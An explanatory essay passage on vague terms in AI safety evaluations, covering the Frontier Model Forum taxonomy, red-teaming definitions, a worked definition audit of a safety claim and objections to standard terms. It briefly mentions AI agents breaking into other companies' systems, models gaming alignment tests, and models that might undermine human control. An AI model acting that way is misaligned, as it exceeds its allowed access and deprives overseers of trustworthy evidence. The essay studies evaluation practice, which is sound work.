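IEC 60050 defines a failure as "loss of ability to perform as required", which leaves open whether "required" refers to the written specification or to what people need. When a faulty sensor activated MCAS on the 737 MAX, the software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so it failed only in the second sense. An engineer and an accident investigator could both cite the official definition and disagree about whether the software had failed.

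### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is one attempt at a shared vocabulary for testing AI models before release. The Forum observes that evaluations differ substantially in their methods, purpose and terminology, and it divides them into three kinds by objective.

| Kind of evaluation | What it measures | What a good result leaves open |
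|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability | The most harmful things the model can do with its safeguards off | Whether someone more skilled could get more out of it |
| Safeguard | What people can get out of it with the safeguards on | What happens if someone removes them |
| Uplift study | How much better people do with the model than without it | Whether other people would gain more |

These names would be useful in a safety case. If an evaluator wrote "low risk in a safeguard evaluation", the developer would at least know that the safeguards had been on.

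The entry for "red-teaming" is less definite. The Forum writes that the term "may refer to" a structured effort to find flaws in an AI model or system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. It took this wording from an October 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Forum adds that red-teaming is usually more adversarial than other tests, because the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker.

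*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "red-teaming" more broadly. More than 20 experts and leaders from AI companies, government and other fields contributed to the paper, and they ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. The proposed specifications would cover both AI systems and "their supporting infrastructure". If a report says that red-teaming found no serious flaws, a reader with this definition may think the testers tried to break into the developer's servers, when they had only tried to get harmful answers out of the model.

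The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and may benefit from such specifications. The recommendation is still worth considering, but this potential benefit is a reason to involve other organisations in writing the definition. The paper also recommends harmonised terminology for the field, though this wasn't among the experts' ten most important priorities.

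The three objectives in the Forum's taxonomy concern what a model can do and what people can do with it. None clearly covers what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. Anthropic's test measures this tendency by giving a model an exercise that has no solution within its scope, and the break-ins of summer 2026 showed why it matters. The Forum called its taxonomy preliminary, so it can add a category. Adding one would be much slower if a law had adopted the three objectives as a complete list.

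### Auditing the definitions in one claim

A definition audit combines several of these methods. Suppose a developer, relying on an outside evaluator's report, tells a government official that "the model was tested in isolation and poses low risk of severe misuse". An auditor asks the developer, the evaluator and the official to write down separately what each key term means before they talk, because otherwise they may copy one another.

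| Key term | Evaluator | Developer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The June version, with safeguards on | The version it is about to release | Every product that uses the model |
| Tested | Ten specialists spent two weeks asking for help with biological and chemical weapons | Testers covered every danger in the safety framework | Testers covered everything that could go badly wrong |
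| In isolation | Without web search or other tools | On machines with no internet access | With no possible effect on outsiders |
| Low risk | No specialist got a complete, usable method | Release adds little to the harm people can already do | Severe harm is unlikely in any given year |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
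| Misuse | Someone asks the model for harmful help | Someone uses the model to do harm | Any harm in which the model plays a part |

The auditor then looks for the bridging premises that would take the official from the evaluator's meanings to the official's own:

1. The release version is no more useful to an attacker than the June version.
2. Web search and other tools would not make it more useful.
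3. If ten specialists fail in two weeks, it is unlikely that any user will succeed in a year.
4. A model that can't help with biological or chemical weapons can't help with a billion-dollar cyberattack either.
5. A model that can't help someone kill thousands of people can't help someone kill 51.
6. The model won't cause severe harm on its own.

Some of these may be true, but the fifth is very doubtful, and the second needs a test. The third is weaker than it looks. If a share *p* of all such specialists could get a usable method out of the model, the chance that ten chosen at random would all fail is (1 − *p*)^10, which is still about 5% when *p* is 26%.

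Neither sense of "in isolation" is a point in the model's favour, although the phrase sounds like one. In the developer's sense, it only describes how safe the test was for other people. In the evaluator's sense, it weakens the evidence, because customers will have the tools that the specialists lacked.

The repaired claim might be:

"In the first two weeks of June, ten specialists tried to get the June version of the model to help them with biological or chemical weapons that could kill thousands of people. Its safeguards were on, and it had no web search or other tools. None of the specialists got a complete, usable method. The test machines could connect only to the model, and the evaluator checked this restriction each morning. The evaluator did not test the release version or assess cyberattacks, smaller attacks or harm that the model might cause on its own."

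The repaired claim no longer includes the words "low risk". To use them, the developer has to define them and supply the missing evidence. The repaired claim is nearly seven times as long as the original and much less reassuring, which is probably why people prefer the original. The audit has produced a list of tests to run next, but it hasn't made the model any safer.

The parties could probably fill in a table like this in an afternoon. Doing the same for every sentence in a safety case would take far longer, so an auditor should start with the top-level claims and with terms that appear in several places. There is no direct evidence that such audits prevent accidents. An audit also relies on honest answers, and it wouldn't have helped with the GM switch.

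### Cooperating without shared meanings

People often work together successfully without agreeing on what their words mean. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer described how this worked at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early 20th century. The same dead animal meant something different to the museum's director, who wanted evidence for a theory of evolution, to amateur collectors, who wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and to trappers, who wanted payment.

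They didn't have to settle those differences, because the director had standardised the record. Collectors had instructions for preserving each animal and noting where and when they found it. Star and Griesemer called things such as specimens and maps "boundary objects", which each group can use in its own way but all of them can recognise. The historian Peter Galison later made a similar point about physicists and engineers, who could exchange results while disagreeing about their wider significance.

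This suggests that teams should standardise what they hand over before they try to standardise concepts. An evaluator and a developer don't need the same idea of "low risk" if the evaluator delivers a log with one row per request and a record of which safeguards were on. Each can calculate what it needs from those data.

The museum's trappers could help collect evidence without endorsing any statement about evolution, but a safety case ends with a conclusion that someone has to accept or reject. When a regulator approves a product because it is "acceptably safe", the people who wrote those words and the people who rely on them need to mean nearly the same thing. Teams can collect evidence together without agreeing on what their terms mean, but this works much less well for the few key terms in the top claim.

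### Objections to standard terms

A shared definition can hide a disagreement. If a developer and a regulator can't agree on how much risk is acceptable, they may settle on a phrase such as "appropriately low" that each can interpret as it likes. The document will look consistent, but the dispute will return when they have to make a decision. Two labelled definitions, such as "low risk per request" and "low risk per user", are often better than a single definition that nobody fully accepts.

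Standardising too early can also lock in a bad concept. The risk is serious in AI, where a list of tests from 2023 would have barely covered agents that break into other companies' systems. Giving each definition a version number and a review date would help, though the people who run the tests would also have to spend time on the reviews.

A more basic objection is that there is little to standardise yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies' safety claims is premature. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, considers the companies' claims about losing control of AI far too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught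 the model to game them. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more concrete evidence first. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, which they mostly do through public documents because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Scientists without a financial interest in AI could join the discussion about standards. Readers could judge the quality of an evaluator's work instead of having to trust its verdict.

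This is a strong argument against treating a definition audit as proof of safety, but a weaker one against clear definitions, which Cotra doesn't oppose. Cotra expects the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first. An audit can also help when a claim is too vague to verify, because it shows which part is vague and what evidence is needed.

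Publishing evidence also makes drift less dangerous, but only if the evidence has clear labels. A column headed "failure" is as ambiguous as the sentence "fails 1% of the time", and a reader may be unable to ask the evaluator what counted as one.

Companies will not publish everything. Cotra acknowledges that outside investigators have to redact commercial secrets, and that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out the prompts it used. When the evidence has to stay private, readers depend on the summary, so clear definitions matter most in those cases.
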